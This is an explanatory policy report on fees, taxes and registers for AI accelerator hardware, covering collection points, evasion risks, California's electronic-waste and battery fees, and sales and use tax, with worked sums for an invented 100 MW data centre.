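# Fees and registration schemes for AI computing hardware: how they are collected, run and evaded

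## What can be charged, and where the money can be collected

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the parallel arithmetic behind AI models, such as a data centre graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments have begun to put levies on this hardware. A levy is any compulsory charge on the hardware or its use, whatever its legal name. The United States puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, and the Canadian province of Alberta has decided on a yearly levy on data centre computing equipment. Elsewhere in North America, governments usually charge sales and property taxes on the machines, according to the Government of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy* consultation page. Alberta has no sales tax and no property tax on machinery, so it needed another kind of charge. Researchers have also proposed a chip register, an official record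 of individual accelerators, their owners and their transfers. Registration could carry a fee.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes several tax concepts that are often confused. The base is what the charge is calculated on. The taxpayer legally owes the money, while the remitter files the return and sends the payment. Incidence describes who ends up poorer once prices and contracts have adjusted. Under a US sales tax, the buyer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter, but how much of the burden the buyer bears depends on whether the shop lowers its price. The collection point is the event that makes the money due and the party it is collected from. For hardware, the event could be a sale, an import or each year of ownership.

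### Purposes, and the line between a fee and a tax

A government may want a levy on accelerators to raise general revenue, recover a particular public cost, or get owners to register. If it wants to recover a cost, such as recycling old servers or paying a regulator's staff, it can divide that cost by the number of accelerators sold. A regulator that costs $20 million a year would require a levy of $10 per accelerator if two million were sold that year. If the government wants owners to register, the revenue hardly matters, but registering has to cost an owner less than staying hidden. A refundable deposit or a lower rate for registered hardware helps, while a steep registration fee discourages owners from registering because they can avoid it by staying off the register.

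Faivre and Cen, writing about AI taxes in general, list correcting harm, redistribution and funding oversight as aims. These aims can conflict, since a levy that discourages purchases also shrinks its own tax base. The revenue may also go to unrelated spending unless the statute earmarks it.

The purpose of the charge also affects whether it is legally a fee or a tax. Faivre and Cen cite the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles tax statistics. It defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government, meaning that the payer gets nothing specific in return. A fee either gets the payer something specific, such as a licence or an entry in a register, or pays for supervision of the payer's industry. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, funds part of its tobacco regulation with user fees on tobacco firms.

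An agency can often set a fee under powers it already has, whereas a tax normally needs the legislature's approval. But a fee has to bear some relation to the cost it covers. If a register costs $5 million a year to run and brings in $500 million, the charge is hard to defend as a fee. Courts in different countries differ on how close that relation must be. Calling the charge a tax has an advantage in the US, where Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

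### An invented data centre for the sums

Levies on different bases are hard to compare unless they are applied to the same facility, so the worked examples use an invented data centre. Its servers can draw 100 megawatts (MW) and run at 80% load. It holds 60,000 accelerators in new servers that cost $3 billion and weigh about 1,100 tonnes. It earns $1 billion a year by renting out computing.

These proportions fit one common product, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized rack with 72 accelerators. Sixty thousand accelerators fill 833 racks. According to TechRadar, each rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, so all 833 would weigh about 1,130 tonnes and draw about 100 MW. Supermicro, a server maker that sells its own version, lists 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack, so the total could be 104 to 112 MW.

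Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts computing equipment at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), or $3 billion for 100 MW. At the research firm Bernstein's estimate of $3.4 million per rack, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the computing hardware for 100 MW would cost $2.8 billion. Bernstein's total for a gigawatt, including buildings, was $35 billion, while Nvidia cited $50–60 billion, so the hardware could well cost more. The 100 MW excludes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, which would bring the hypothetical site to 130 MW. Legislators who set a threshold in megawatts therefore have to specify whether it applies to the computing equipment or the whole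 facility.

The $1 billion in receipts is the least certain figure and is reasonable only as an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's cost model for a large US site gives $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $850 million for 100 MW, which receipts of $1 billion would cover. An earlier version, for a 100 MW site with older servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt, or $1.08 billion, which they would not cover. Shortening the assumed life of the equipment to three years also raises the cost well above $1 billion. The model assumes 71% utilisation, a little below the invented 80%.

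### Choosing a base

The simplest base for a charge is the unit, and the invented data centre has 60,000 of them. Units are easy to count and each has a serial number, but a flat charge ignores how much a unit can do, and units keep getting more powerful. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's next generation of hardware to hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Bernstein's figures for the GB200 imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt. A flat charge per rack would therefore collect 40% less from a gigawatt that costs a third more to build. So would a flat charge per accelerator, as long as each rack still holds 72.

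Weight suits a recycling charge, because recyclers handle equipment by the tonne, but it is almost useless as a measure of value. In the example, each accelerator accounts for about 18 kilograms of equipment, much of it metal frame, cabling and cooling. The servers cost about $2,700 a kilogram, so a levy of $1 a kilogram would raise less than 0.04% of the purchase price, or $1.1 million.

A levy based on price keeps up with new generations of hardware without any change in the law, but it works badly where there is no ordinary sale. Google, for example, designs TPUs and installs them in its own data centres, so the tax office would have to accept or construct an internal value. If the levy covers only hardware, sellers can also move part of the bill to software and support.

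Computing performance, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), seems closer to what an AI levy is meant to charge for. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI output instead, concedes that computing may be easier to audit and notes that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. It objects that operations are an unstable guide to the economic value AI displaces. To avoid disputes, the statute must also specify the numerical precision at which operations are counted, because the same chip performs roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

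Electricity use and receipts both measure activity. The servers in the example use about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours), which the utility meters. But the meter cannot separate AI from other computing, and under a fee on electricity, the owner of an efficient new chip pays less per calculation than the owner of an old one. Receipts leave out the computing a company does for itself, which is a great deal at the largest technology firms.

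Hardware has an advantage over more abstract bases because an inspector can find an accelerator. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), doubted that anyone could define one "robot" or one "token", the small piece of text that a language model processes. Deciding which processors count as AI accelerators is harder than finding them. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) argues that firms will relabel hardware to avoid a narrow definition, and that a wide one will cover everything with a processor, including GPUs used for video games.

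Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, sort such charges by whether they fall on the stock of hardware or on the flow of computing it produces. A levy on owning accelerators is a tax on capital, owed in the same amount whether or not the machines run, while a levy on tokens or computing time varies with use. As long as people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the flow only at final consumption and exempt business use. They rely on a result Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971, that taxes on inputs to production waste resources in a way that a tax on final consumption does not. They treat a hardware tax as a secondary source of revenue until a much later stage, when autonomous AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces. Other economists reject compute taxes altogether. These objections concern taxes meant to raise revenue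 and have little force against a recovery charge of $10 on a $50,000 piece of equipment.

A one-off charge on hardware can be converted to a yearly amount and compared with a yearly charge on receipts. Epoch AI assumes in its model that an owner must earn back 24% of the price of servers and networking each year to cover wear and the return on capital. A 1% levy on the $3 billion purchase is $30 million once, or about $7.2 million a year on that assumption, which is 0.7% of receipts. If customers left and load fell by half, a levy on receipts would fall as receipts fell, but the purchase levy would not change.

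### From designer to scrapyard

Many parties handle an accelerator, and almost all of them already keep a record that a tax office could use. The numbers of firms below are only orders of magnitude.

| Stage | Possible remitter | Rough number | Existing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, cloud companies with their own chips | One or two dozen of any size | Sales ledger, part numbers |
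| Foundry | Chip manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan | A handful | Wafer invoices, lot numbers |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialists such as ASE and Amkor | A handful | Test record and serial number of each finished chip |
| Server making | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | A few dozen | Parts list, server serial numbers, invoices |
| Import | The importer on the customs declaration | Hundreds | Customs entry with product code, value and quantity |
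| Distribution | Distributors and resellers | Hundreds to thousands | Invoices, sales tax or VAT returns |
| Operation | Data centre operator or equipment owner | A few giants, then thousands | Asset ledger, electricity bills |
| Resale | Brokers, auction houses, former owners | Unknown, probably thousands | An invoice, sometimes nothing |
| Scrap | Recyclers and refurbishers | Hundreds to thousands | Weight tickets, destruction certificates |

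The foundry prints many chips on each silicon wafer, and some of them fail. The number of units doesn't match the number of usable accelerators until packaging, when a firm joins the working silicon to its memory and tests the result. Packaging would be an excellent place to count accelerators, but most of it happens in Asia, out of reach of governments elsewhere. Chip designers are few, and some are very profitable. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on designers separately from a tax on owners. In their view, a government can efficiently tax the monopoly profits a producer earns beyond a normal return.

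The border is the earliest point in the supply chain that most countries control. By then the accelerators are often already installed in servers, and the customs entry normally gives the number and value of the servers but not the number or model of the chips inside. An importer can supply those details from the parts list if the law requires it.

AI computing hardware is concentrated, although many companies operate it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page groups Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle as the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing infrastructure. Late in 2025, the 13 large US sites in Epoch AI's database held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide in recent years. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, most of them privately owned. Large sites are hard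 to hide, since Epoch AI estimates their capacity from permits and from satellite images of the cooling equipment. But the images do not show who owns the servers. Under co-location, customers place their own machines in another firm's building, so the landlord receives the electricity bill while records of the equipment stay with the tenant.

After that, there are fewer records. A second-hand accelerator keeps its serial number, but nobody has to report the new owner unless a register exists. Recyclers usually record it only as part of a total weight.

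### Few remitters against knowledge of the final use

Tax administrations prefer a short list of large remitters because monitoring a firm has a fixed cost, however little it remits. Diesel tax provides unusually good evidence that the choice of remitter matters. *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013) compares US states that collected the tax at different stages and changed stage at different times. In the early 1980s the states were almost evenly divided between collecting from retail stations and collecting from wholesale distributors. Over the next two decades many shifted collection away from stations and towards prime suppliers, which hold fuel at bulk terminals. The federal government moved collection from retailers to distributors in 1988 and to prime suppliers in 1994. The country has 1,343 active terminals, far fewer than its filling stations.

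In these data, prices depended on who remitted the tax, although in theory they should not. When states collected above the retail level, they took in more revenue and more of the tax appeared in the pump price. Both changed at the date of the switch, so a slow underlying trend is an unlikely cause. The journal version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), reports the same pattern.

Kopczuk and colleagues offer evasion as the explanation, which a small model can illustrate. A station sells *q* gallons, owes a tax *t* on each and hides *e* of them from the tax office. It hides gallons until the cost of concealing one more, in effort and expected penalties, equals *t*. Competition from new entrants makes stations pass the gain on to customers, so the retail price rises by only 1 − *e*/*q* of the tax. If stations hide a fifth of their sales, a $1 tax adds 80 cents to the price. When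 stations differ in their ability to evade, a higher tax attracts the skilled evaders and drives others out. If resellers had to remit a $1,000 levy on each accelerator and a fifth of sales were again hidden, an honest reseller would owe the full $1,000 but could add only about $800 to the price. The arithmetic assumes free entry, which is much more realistic for chip resellers than for chip designers.

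Early collection has its own drawback, which diesel also illustrates. Heating oil and road diesel are chemically the same, but only road use is taxed. A filling station can hardly claim that its fuel is for heating, but a supplier further up the chain can claim that a load is heating oil and then sell it to stations. Such false claims cost 25–30% of revenue until October 1993, when terminals had to start dyeing untaxed fuel red. Distributors also evaded the tax through a "daisy chain", in which fuel passed on paper through a series of dummy companies until the one that owed the tax disappeared.

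Accelerators raise the same difficulty as diesel, but they have no equivalent of the dye that marks exempt fuel. The same chip can train a language model or forecast the weather, and neither the designer nor the importer can tell from an invoice which it will do. An end-use exemption, which depends on what the buyer will do with the hardware, can therefore work in two ways. The seller can take the buyer's word and charge nothing, or everyone can pay first and exempt buyers can claim refunds, which officials must check one by one. A government that only wants revenue can drop the exemption and collect the fee early in the supply chain, but a register meant to show who has the chips must also record transfers after the first sale.

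Owners can reduce or escape a levy at any of these points, either legally (avoidance) or illegally (evasion). In Faivre and Cen's examples of avoidance, a firm moves its computing to another jurisdiction, restructures to stay under a threshold, or builds its own data centre when the tax falls only on rented computing. Evasion includes declaring a false customs value, selling hardware off the books or making up an end use. Leakage is the share of the intended base that escapes by either route. If the operator of the invented data centre lawfully installs 6,000 of its 60,000 accelerators across the border and fails to declare another 3,000, leakage is 15%, and evasion accounts for a third of it. Better audits could recover the 3,000, but recovering the other 6,000 would take a change in the law or an agreement with the neighbouring government.

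## California's recycling fee, collected from shoppers at the till

Since 2005, anyone who buys a television or monitor in California has paid a small fee at the till for the collection and recycling of old electronics. The buyer owes the fee and the shop remits it, so there are many remitters. The Electronic Waste Recycling Act of 2003 created the fee, and Senate Bill 1215, passed in 2022, extended it to products with built-in batteries from January 2026.

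Two agencies handle most of the administration. The Department of Resources Recycling and Recovery (CalRecycle) sets the rates, approves recyclers and pays them. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) registers sellers, processes their returns and collects the fee from them. A third agency, the Department of Toxic Substances Control, decides which screens carry the fee and inspects the recyclers.

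### Products and rates

CDTFA's *Covered Electronic Waste Recycling Fees Guide* describes two fees, one on video display devices, such as televisions, monitors and laptops, and one on products whose battery the user cannot easily remove with common household tools. The second fee covers phones, wireless earphones, electric toothbrushes and singing greeting cards, one of the examples in the Los Angeles Times' *New California fee targets batteries in PlayStations, power tools and singing cards* (2026). No product is subject to both fees, so a laptop subject to the screen fee is exempt from the battery fee. The law also excludes certain medical devices, energy storage systems and nicotine vapes. Both fees apply to sales and leases of new and refurbished goods.

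| Product | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Screen of more than 4 but less than 15 inches | $4 |
| Screen of at least 15 but less than 35 inches | $5 |
| Screen of 35 inches or more | $6 |
| Product with a built-in battery | 1.5% of the retail price, at most $15 |

The screen amounts come from CalRecycle's *Covered Electronic (CEW) Waste Recycling Fee* page. According to CalRecycle, the state approved a regulation on 24 September 2026 that will lower the battery fee's cap to $1 on 1 January 2027.

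Fires were a large part of the case for the extension. The Los Angeles Times reported that a lithium-ion battery started a fire at a San Carlos recycling plant in 2016, causing $8.5 million in damage. The plant's yearly insurance premium then rose from $180,000 to $3.2 million, and local ratepayers paid the increase.

### How CalRecycle arrived at 1.5%

The statute ties the battery fee to the programme's "reasonable regulatory costs", so CalRecycle had to estimate a budget first and derive the fee from it. The agency's *Covered Battery-Embedded Waste Recycling Fee Methodology* (2025) sets out the calculation. Nobody knew how many pounds of battery products recyclers would handle, so the agency used the 2024 figure for screens, 64 million pounds, and multiplied it by a payment of $1.15 a pound to get $73.6 million. It added $9.5 million for its own operations, $6.5 million for other departments,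 $10 million for economic uncertainty and a $5 million reserve, for a target of about $105 million.

CalRecycle then estimated the fee's base, yearly California sales of products with built-in batteries, in two ways. One method used market research on six types of product, and the other used federal data on household spending. Both gave roughly $12.6 billion, more than two-thirds of it from phones. CalRecycle took the 1% gap between the results as a sign of reliability. But the results were not fully independent, because in both methods its staff had judged from shop listings what share of each category had built-in batteries.

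A rate of 0.84% would reach the target if every seller collected the fee. For the first year, however, CalRecycle assumed that sellers would collect it on only 80% of phone sales and 15% of all other sales, which reduced the effective base to $7.5 billion and raised the rate to 1.5%.

The $15 cap came later, after public comments pointed out that the products ranged from light-up trinkets in dollar stores to watches costing more than $1 million. To set the cap, CalRecycle averaged the prices of five representative smartphones, which came to $1,020, and took 1.5% of that, or about $15. The cap would reduce the fund's revenue from phones by only about 4%.

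Even so, before the fee began, a commentator quoted in Resource Recycling (2025) called 1.5% on higher-end products "beyond what's needed to actually cover the cost of recycling." The $1 cap largely meets that objection. A 1.5% fee reaches $1 at a price of $67, so from 2027 nearly every phone will have a flat $1 fee. To raise $105 million at no more than $1 an item, the state would have to collect the fee on at least 105 million products a year, nearly three for each resident. The agency must therefore expect to need far less new money than it did in 2025.

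### What the retailer does

By 1 July each year, manufacturers must tell their retailers, by brand and model number, which of their products carry the battery fee, and send CalRecycle a copy of the notice. CalRecycle compiles the notices into public lists that include each product's barcode number. The retailer then opens a battery-fee account with CDTFA, separate from its sales tax permit and any screen-fee account, and programs its tills with the fee's percentage and cap.

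The retailer adds the fee to the bill at the sale. The statute, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires a separate line for it on the receipt. The retailer files a return each quarter. According to CDTFA, the first battery return covered January to March 2026 and was due on 30 April, and the retailer may keep up to 3% of the fee to cover its costs. On a $1,000 phone the fee is $15, so the retailer can keep 45 cents and send the state $14.55, though under the 2027 cap it will be able to keep only three cents.

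A retailer can also pay the fee itself instead of charging the customer, or pay it to its supplier, which then registers and remits the money. The second option moves collection one stage up the supply chain, where fewer businesses need to remit the fee. European countries go further and place the duty on producers and importers from the start.

CDTFA has identified about 15,000 retailers that sell battery products in California, according to a California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill. This is an estimate of how many should register, and the number of open accounts may be much lower. If all 15,000 registered and collected the $105 million target between them, they would average $7,000 each. The 3% allowance would then give the average shop about $210 a year to cover reprogramming its tills and filing four returns. Phone sellers would collect far more than the average, and toy shops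 far less.

### From the fund to the recycler

The fee pays the firms that collect and dismantle the waste. Unlike a deposit, it is not refunded when the buyer returns a device. A collector takes in an old screen and passes it to an approved recycler, which dismantles it and bills the state by weight. CalRecycle's *Covered Electronic Waste Recycling Program Update* puts the payment at $1.19 a pound for cathode ray tube sets and $1.16 for other screens. The recycler must pay the collector 40 cents of that. The programme had 291 approved collectors and 21 approved recyclers in June 2025, and some firms were counted in both groups.

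Recyclers claimed $80 million in 2025 for 67 million pounds of screens. That is about $36 for each of the 2.2 million devices transferred within the system that year, or six to nine times the fee on a new screen. The fund can stay solvent only because Californians buy many more screens than recyclers dismantle. Even if every buyer paid the top fee of $6, covering the claims would take more than 13 million sales a year.

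The cost per pound has also risen steeply. In 2008 recyclers claimed $96 million for 220 million pounds, or 44 cents a pound. By 2025 the weight had fallen 70%, but the amount claimed had fallen only 17%. A per-device fee doesn't adjust automatically to such changes, so the statute requires CalRecycle to review the screen fee at least every two years. The 2025 review left it at $4, $5 and $6.

California Department of Finance figures show CalRecycle spending $82–83 million a year from the screen-fee account in three successive budget years, most of it on payments to recyclers. Because the fee has to keep the account solvent, long-run revenue must be close to total spending. CDTFA's e-waste fee programme cost much less, rising from $2.9 million in the first of three budget years to $5.5 million in the second and $6.7 million in the third, according to the same department. Its staff grew from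 about 13 to 37. The battery fee probably explains only part of that growth, since the same table shows similar jumps for several of CDTFA's other small fee programmes.

CalRecycle budgeted $16 million, or 15% of the target, to administer the battery fee, and the retailers' allowance adds about $3 million. Much of this total pays for approving recyclers and checking their claims, which a levy meant only to raise revenue would not require.

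### Sellers who do not collect

CalRecycle's compliance assumptions imply that the fee would go unpaid on 40% of sales by value in the first year. The unpaid share would be 20% for phones and 85% for all other products. These are planning figures rather than audit results, but they have some basis in experience. Compliance ranged from about 50% to 80% in the first years of the screen fee and of a fee on lead-acid batteries. Revenue from the screen fee took more than a year to come close to the level implied by actual sales.

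The agency attributes the expected shortfall mainly to confusion over which products count. A shop can see that a phone has a sealed battery, but someone may have to open a remote-controlled toy to check. Shoppers who pay the fee are charged a higher rate as a result, since the confusion accounts for most of the gap between 0.84% and 1.5%. CalRecycle expected that the rate could fall to nearly 1% once more sellers complied.

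California now has a second battery programme, which can lead buyers to add to the confusion. The National Law Review's *Amended California Battery EPR Bill Now Law* explains that easily removable batteries may fall under a separate scheme that producers run and finance. A manufacturer could lawfully avoid the till fee by making a product's battery easy to remove, but a fee of $15 or less gives it little reason to do so.

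The state has a harder time collecting the fee from remote sellers. An out-of-state retailer that sells to Californians can register with CDTFA and file like a local shop. If the seller charges no fee, the buyer must register and pay the state directly, whether the purchase is for personal or business use. A shopper who owes 60 cents on a $40 toothbrush is unlikely to open an account, and pursuing the debt would cost the state far more than that. The rule is more realistic for a company that buys servers by the thousand and already keeps books that CDTFA can audit. A 2021 law, AB 1402, made online marketplaces responsible for the screen fee on goods that other firms sell through them, so each marketplace remits the fee on behalf of many small sellers.

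Retailers charge no battery fee on goods they ship directly to an address outside California, according to the New Car Dealers of San Diego, but the fee applies if the buyer takes possession inside the state.

### Recyclers who claim too much

A seller who evades the fee costs the fund a few dollars per item. A recycler who makes a false claim costs it much more, because the state pays out far more per device than it collects. At $1.16 a pound, a recycler who passed off a 40,000-pound truckload of old screens from another state as Californian waste would receive about $46,000. No buyer paid California's fee on those screens, and they look the same as local ones.

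California relies mainly on paperwork to prevent false claims. The statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 42476*, requires documents showing that the waste came from within the state before payment is made. CalRecycle can fine anyone who makes false statements in those documents, and state inspectors of weights and measures check that recyclers weigh the waste correctly.

CalRecycle has refused between 1% and 12% of the money claimed each year because the documents did not meet the rules. From the start of the programme to December 2025, its adjustments came to about $27 million, or 1.9% of roughly $1.4 billion in claims. That total is a poor measure of fraud, because it surely includes some claims for genuine Californian waste that were only missing a form, and it leaves out any claims forged well enough to pass.

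A fee on accelerators would face this risk only if it funded payments at the end of the hardware's life. Serial numbers would then help a great deal, because the state could reject a recycler's claim for any accelerator whose serial number had no fee on record. Inspectors have no such record to check for a pound of crushed screen.

### Servers and accelerators

Most AI servers are subject to neither fee. They have no screen, so the first does not apply. The second depends on how the battery is fitted. A typical server has a coin cell that keeps its clock running and that a technician can lift out of its socket. Backup battery packs usually slide out of the rack, and an accelerator on its own generally has no battery. But the law makes no general exception for business equipment, so a server with a battery soldered to its board could well be subject to the second fee. Each manufacturer decides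 which of its own products meet the definition.

If the fee applied to all the equipment in the invented data centre, the total would depend on what counts as one product. Each of the 833 racks holds 18 trays of four accelerators. If each rack is one product, the 2026 fee is $15 × 833, or about $12,500. If each tray is a product, it is about $225,000. Without the $15 cap, 1.5% of $3 billion would be $45 million. CalRecycle has faced the same question for ordinary goods, and its *SB 1215 Covered Battery-Embedded Products Emergency Regulations* propose rules for the fee on bundles and combined packages.

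| Charge on the invented data centre | Amount | Share of the $3 billion hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fee, one product per rack, $15 cap | $12,500 | 0.0004% |
| Battery fee, one product per tray, $15 cap | $225,000 | 0.0075% |
| Flat fee of $5 per accelerator | $300,000 | 0.01% |
| California's recycling payment on 1,100 tonnes | $2.8 million | 0.09% |
| Battery fee of 1.5% without a cap | $45 million | 1.5% |

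A flat fee avoids the argument over racks and trays if the law names the accelerator as the unit. At $5 each, the middle of California's screen fees, the data centre would owe $300,000. A flat fee is a larger share of the price on cheap goods. The $6 fee on a $300 television is 2% of the price. A 2% fee on an accelerator that costs $50,000, including its share of the server, would be $1,000, and the data centre would owe $60 million.

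No operator would cancel or move a $3 billion purchase over $300,000. A flat consumer-style fee would therefore not slow purchases, and it would add little to general revenue, but it would also give buyers almost no reason to evade it. By the logic of Kopczuk and colleagues' evasion model, nobody would hide a $50,000 machine to save $5. The sellers most likely to miss such a fee are those who do not know that it applies. A published list of accelerator part numbers would prevent much of this, since it would be far shorter than a list of every product with a sealed battery, including toys and toothbrushes.

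Collection would be cheap as well. One server maker could charge the whole $300,000 on a few invoices, and a 3% allowance would let it keep $9,000 for collecting the fee. An auditor who found the charge missing would recover more from that one company than from thousands of small shops. The fee would be a larger share of the price of old hardware. If it applied to refurbished goods, as California's does, the same accelerator could owe another $5 at resale, when it might be worth only $500.

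As a recycling charge, however, $5 might be too little. The data centre's equipment weighs 1,100 tonnes, or about 2.4 million pounds. At the $1.16 a pound that California pays for flat screens, recycling it would cost $2.8 million, nearly ten times what a $5 fee would raise. Covering that cost would take a fee of about $47 per accelerator. The screen rate probably overstates the cost, because servers contain metals and reusable parts that recyclers will pay for. Even a $47 fee would add less than 0.1% to the price of the hardware.

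## Sales and use tax on servers bought by data centres

Most US states already have a general sales tax that covers servers along with other goods. At a rate of 6%, the hypothetical data centre would owe $180 million on its $3 billion of hardware, or $3,000 per accelerator. California's capped recycling fee on the same equipment would be at most $225,000. Sales taxes bring in 30.4% of state tax revenue, according to the Tax Foundation's *State Sales Tax Reform Guide*, so the states have long had the seller accounts, returns and auditors needed to collect such a charge. In most of these states, however, the legislature has exempted data centre equipment, so a large data centre can avoid the whole $180 million.

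### A purchase from invoice to audit

When a data centre operator orders racks from a server maker in another state, the server maker adds the tax to the invoice, collects it and sends it to the state where it delivers the racks. Avalara's *Washington sales tax guide* describes the seller as the state's agent, and the money never belongs to the seller. Until 2018, a state could require this only of sellers with a physical presence inside its borders. The Supreme Court removed that condition in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, which increased the number of sellers who must collect, as the Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Expand Auditing Activity* noted. Small remote sellers are often still exempt. Avalara's *From data analysis to whistleblowers* (2020) gives a typical limit of $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year. A single GB200 rack costs about $3.4 million, so selling one would exceed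 that limit.

Only the last sale in the chain bears the tax. A distributor that buys the racks to resell them pays no tax if it gives the server maker a resale certificate, a signed statement that includes its tax registration number. It then charges the operator the tax. A buyer that is exempt for another reason, such as a data centre exemption, gives the seller an exemption certificate instead. The seller has to keep these documents because states generally presume that a sale is taxable until someone shows otherwise. Minnesota's sales tax law has a section on this presumption and the burden of proof. The accounting firm Kahn Litwin warns in *The Hidden Costs of Non-Compliance* that auditors often refuse incomplete certificates. A seller without a valid certificate may owe tax that it never collected, so a missing signature could put $180 million in dispute on this order.

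A large buyer with a direct-pay permit can pay suppliers the price before tax, then calculate the tax itself and send it to the state with its own return. This suits a cloud company that buys racks centrally and decides later which site they will go to. The state loses the seller's check on the amount due, but it can regularly audit the books of one large taxpayer.

If no seller charged the tax and the buyer has no exemption, the buyer owes use tax at the same rate. In California, a business without a seller's permit must register to pay it if the business buys more than $10,000 of goods a year on which the tax is still unpaid. The Legislature adopted that test in a 2023 law, AB 1097. According to CDTFA's *Publication 44, District Taxes (Sales and Use Taxes)*, the test will revert in 2029 to one based on $100,000 of yearly receipts. Buyers below the limit can declare use tax on their state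 income tax return, as CDTFA's *Qualified Purchaser Program* page explains.

An auditor can find undeclared use tax in the buyer's accounts. California's auditors trace entries in selected ledger accounts to their invoices, according to the law firm Brotman Law in *CDTFA Sales Tax Audits*. If the asset ledger lists a rack and its invoice shows no tax, the omission is easy to spot. CDTFA works on a three-year audit cycle and gives priority to the largest taxpayers. In 2024–25 its auditors found $745 million in unpaid tax, after refunds, at a cost of $205 million, according to its *Annual Report on Sales and Use Tax Audit and Collection Activities* (2025). They found $190 million in just 19 large audits. An operator that failed to declare $180 million in use tax would owe nearly as much.

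Sales and use tax is cheap to collect relative to the revenue it raises. Washington State Department of Revenue's *Revenue at a Glance* (2024) reports an average cost of 56 cents per $100 collected across all the taxes the department handles. At that rate, collecting $180 million would cost about $1 million, though adding one large entry to an existing return probably costs far less. Allowances for sellers can cost more than the administration. Missouri lets retailers keep part of the tax if they pay on time, and the Missouri State Auditor's *Department of Revenue Sales, Use, and Marijuana Taxes* (2026) criticises this discount as the most generous in the country. On $180 million of tax, an uncapped 2% allowance would give the server maker $3.6 million, although its only extra work would be adding a line to its invoices.

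### Delivery, leases and affiliates

The operator's tax bill depends on where the racks arrive and on who owns them.

| Arrangement | Tax on the invented data centre |
|---|---|
| Purchase, delivery in a state with a 6% rate | $180 million once |
| The same purchase with a valid exemption | Nothing |
| Delivery in a state without sales tax, where the racks stay | Nothing |
| Delivery in a state without sales tax, then a move to a 6% state for use there | $180 million in use tax |
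| Lease at 24% of the hardware price a year, in a 6% state | $43 million a year |
| Purchase from which the exemption disappears halfway through delivery | $90 million |

When goods are shipped across a state line, the destination normally determines which state's tax applies, and often the local rate as well. Combined rates in Washington State run from 7.0% to 10.5%, according to Avalara, so the hypothetical data centre would owe $210 million at the lowest rate and $315 million at the highest. Neighbouring Oregon has no sales tax, but an operator that took delivery there and trucked the racks to Washington would owe Washington use tax on them. To avoid the tax lawfully, the operator would have to put the data centre itself in Oregon.

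In a lease, a finance company typically buys the racks with a resale certificate, and the operator pays tax on each rental payment. The table sets the rent at Epoch AI's 24% yearly cost of ownership. Over five years the tax would total $216 million, more than on a purchase, because the rent includes the finance company's return. But the operator pays later, and it may stop paying the tax if it moves the servers to a state without one. Some states treat certain leases as sales and charge the full tax at the start. An operator that rents out whole servers might also claim to be buying them for resale. Whether that claim succeeds depends on whether state law treats its contracts as equipment rentals or as a service.

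An order of 60,000 accelerators is unlikely to arrive on one day. The operator normally reports the tax on each batch for the period in which it arrives, under the rules then in force. If the law changes between deliveries, batches from the same order can be taxed under different rules unless the legislature protects existing contracts.

A corporate group can have one company buy the racks for resale and lease them to the affiliate that runs the site. A low internal rent then reduces the tax, so auditors have reason to compare the rent with market rates. But if the affiliate holds the exemption and another company places the order, the exemption certificate may not cover the purchase.

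### How much tax goes unpaid

Washington State's Department of Revenue has measured non-compliance for many years. For its *2018 Compliance Study*, it took a random sample of audits from 2013 to 2016, grouped by firm size and industry, and scaled the results up to all registered businesses for calendar year 2014. Its *2005 Compliance Study* and *2010 Compliance Study* give earlier results.

| Washington study | Sales tax unpaid, share of liability | Use tax unpaid, share of liability |
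|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.3% | 27.9% |
| 2005 | 1.1% | 19.5% |
| 2008 | 1.7% | 25.5% |
| 2010 | 1.0% | 23.0% |
| 2016 | 1.8% | 21.5% |
| 2018 | 0.9% | 14.9% |

In the 2018 study, businesses failed to report about $70 million in sales tax and about the same amount in use tax, although they reported 20 times as much sales tax as use tax. The unreported amounts are net of overpayments and include only what an auditor would find. They also leave out unregistered firms and private individuals, so the true gap is larger.

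Minnesota used a different method and also found that a much larger share of use tax than of sales tax went unpaid. Hoheisel (2008) explained in *Minnesota Consumption Tax Model and Sales Tax Gap* that the state modelled what it would collect if everyone paid and subtracted actual collections before audits. It then used audit results to divide this gap between firms that filed returns and those that did not. For 2004, the filers' gap was 4.3% of collections for sales tax and 68.9% for use tax, or about 4% and 41% of the tax owed, which is the basis for Washington's percentages.

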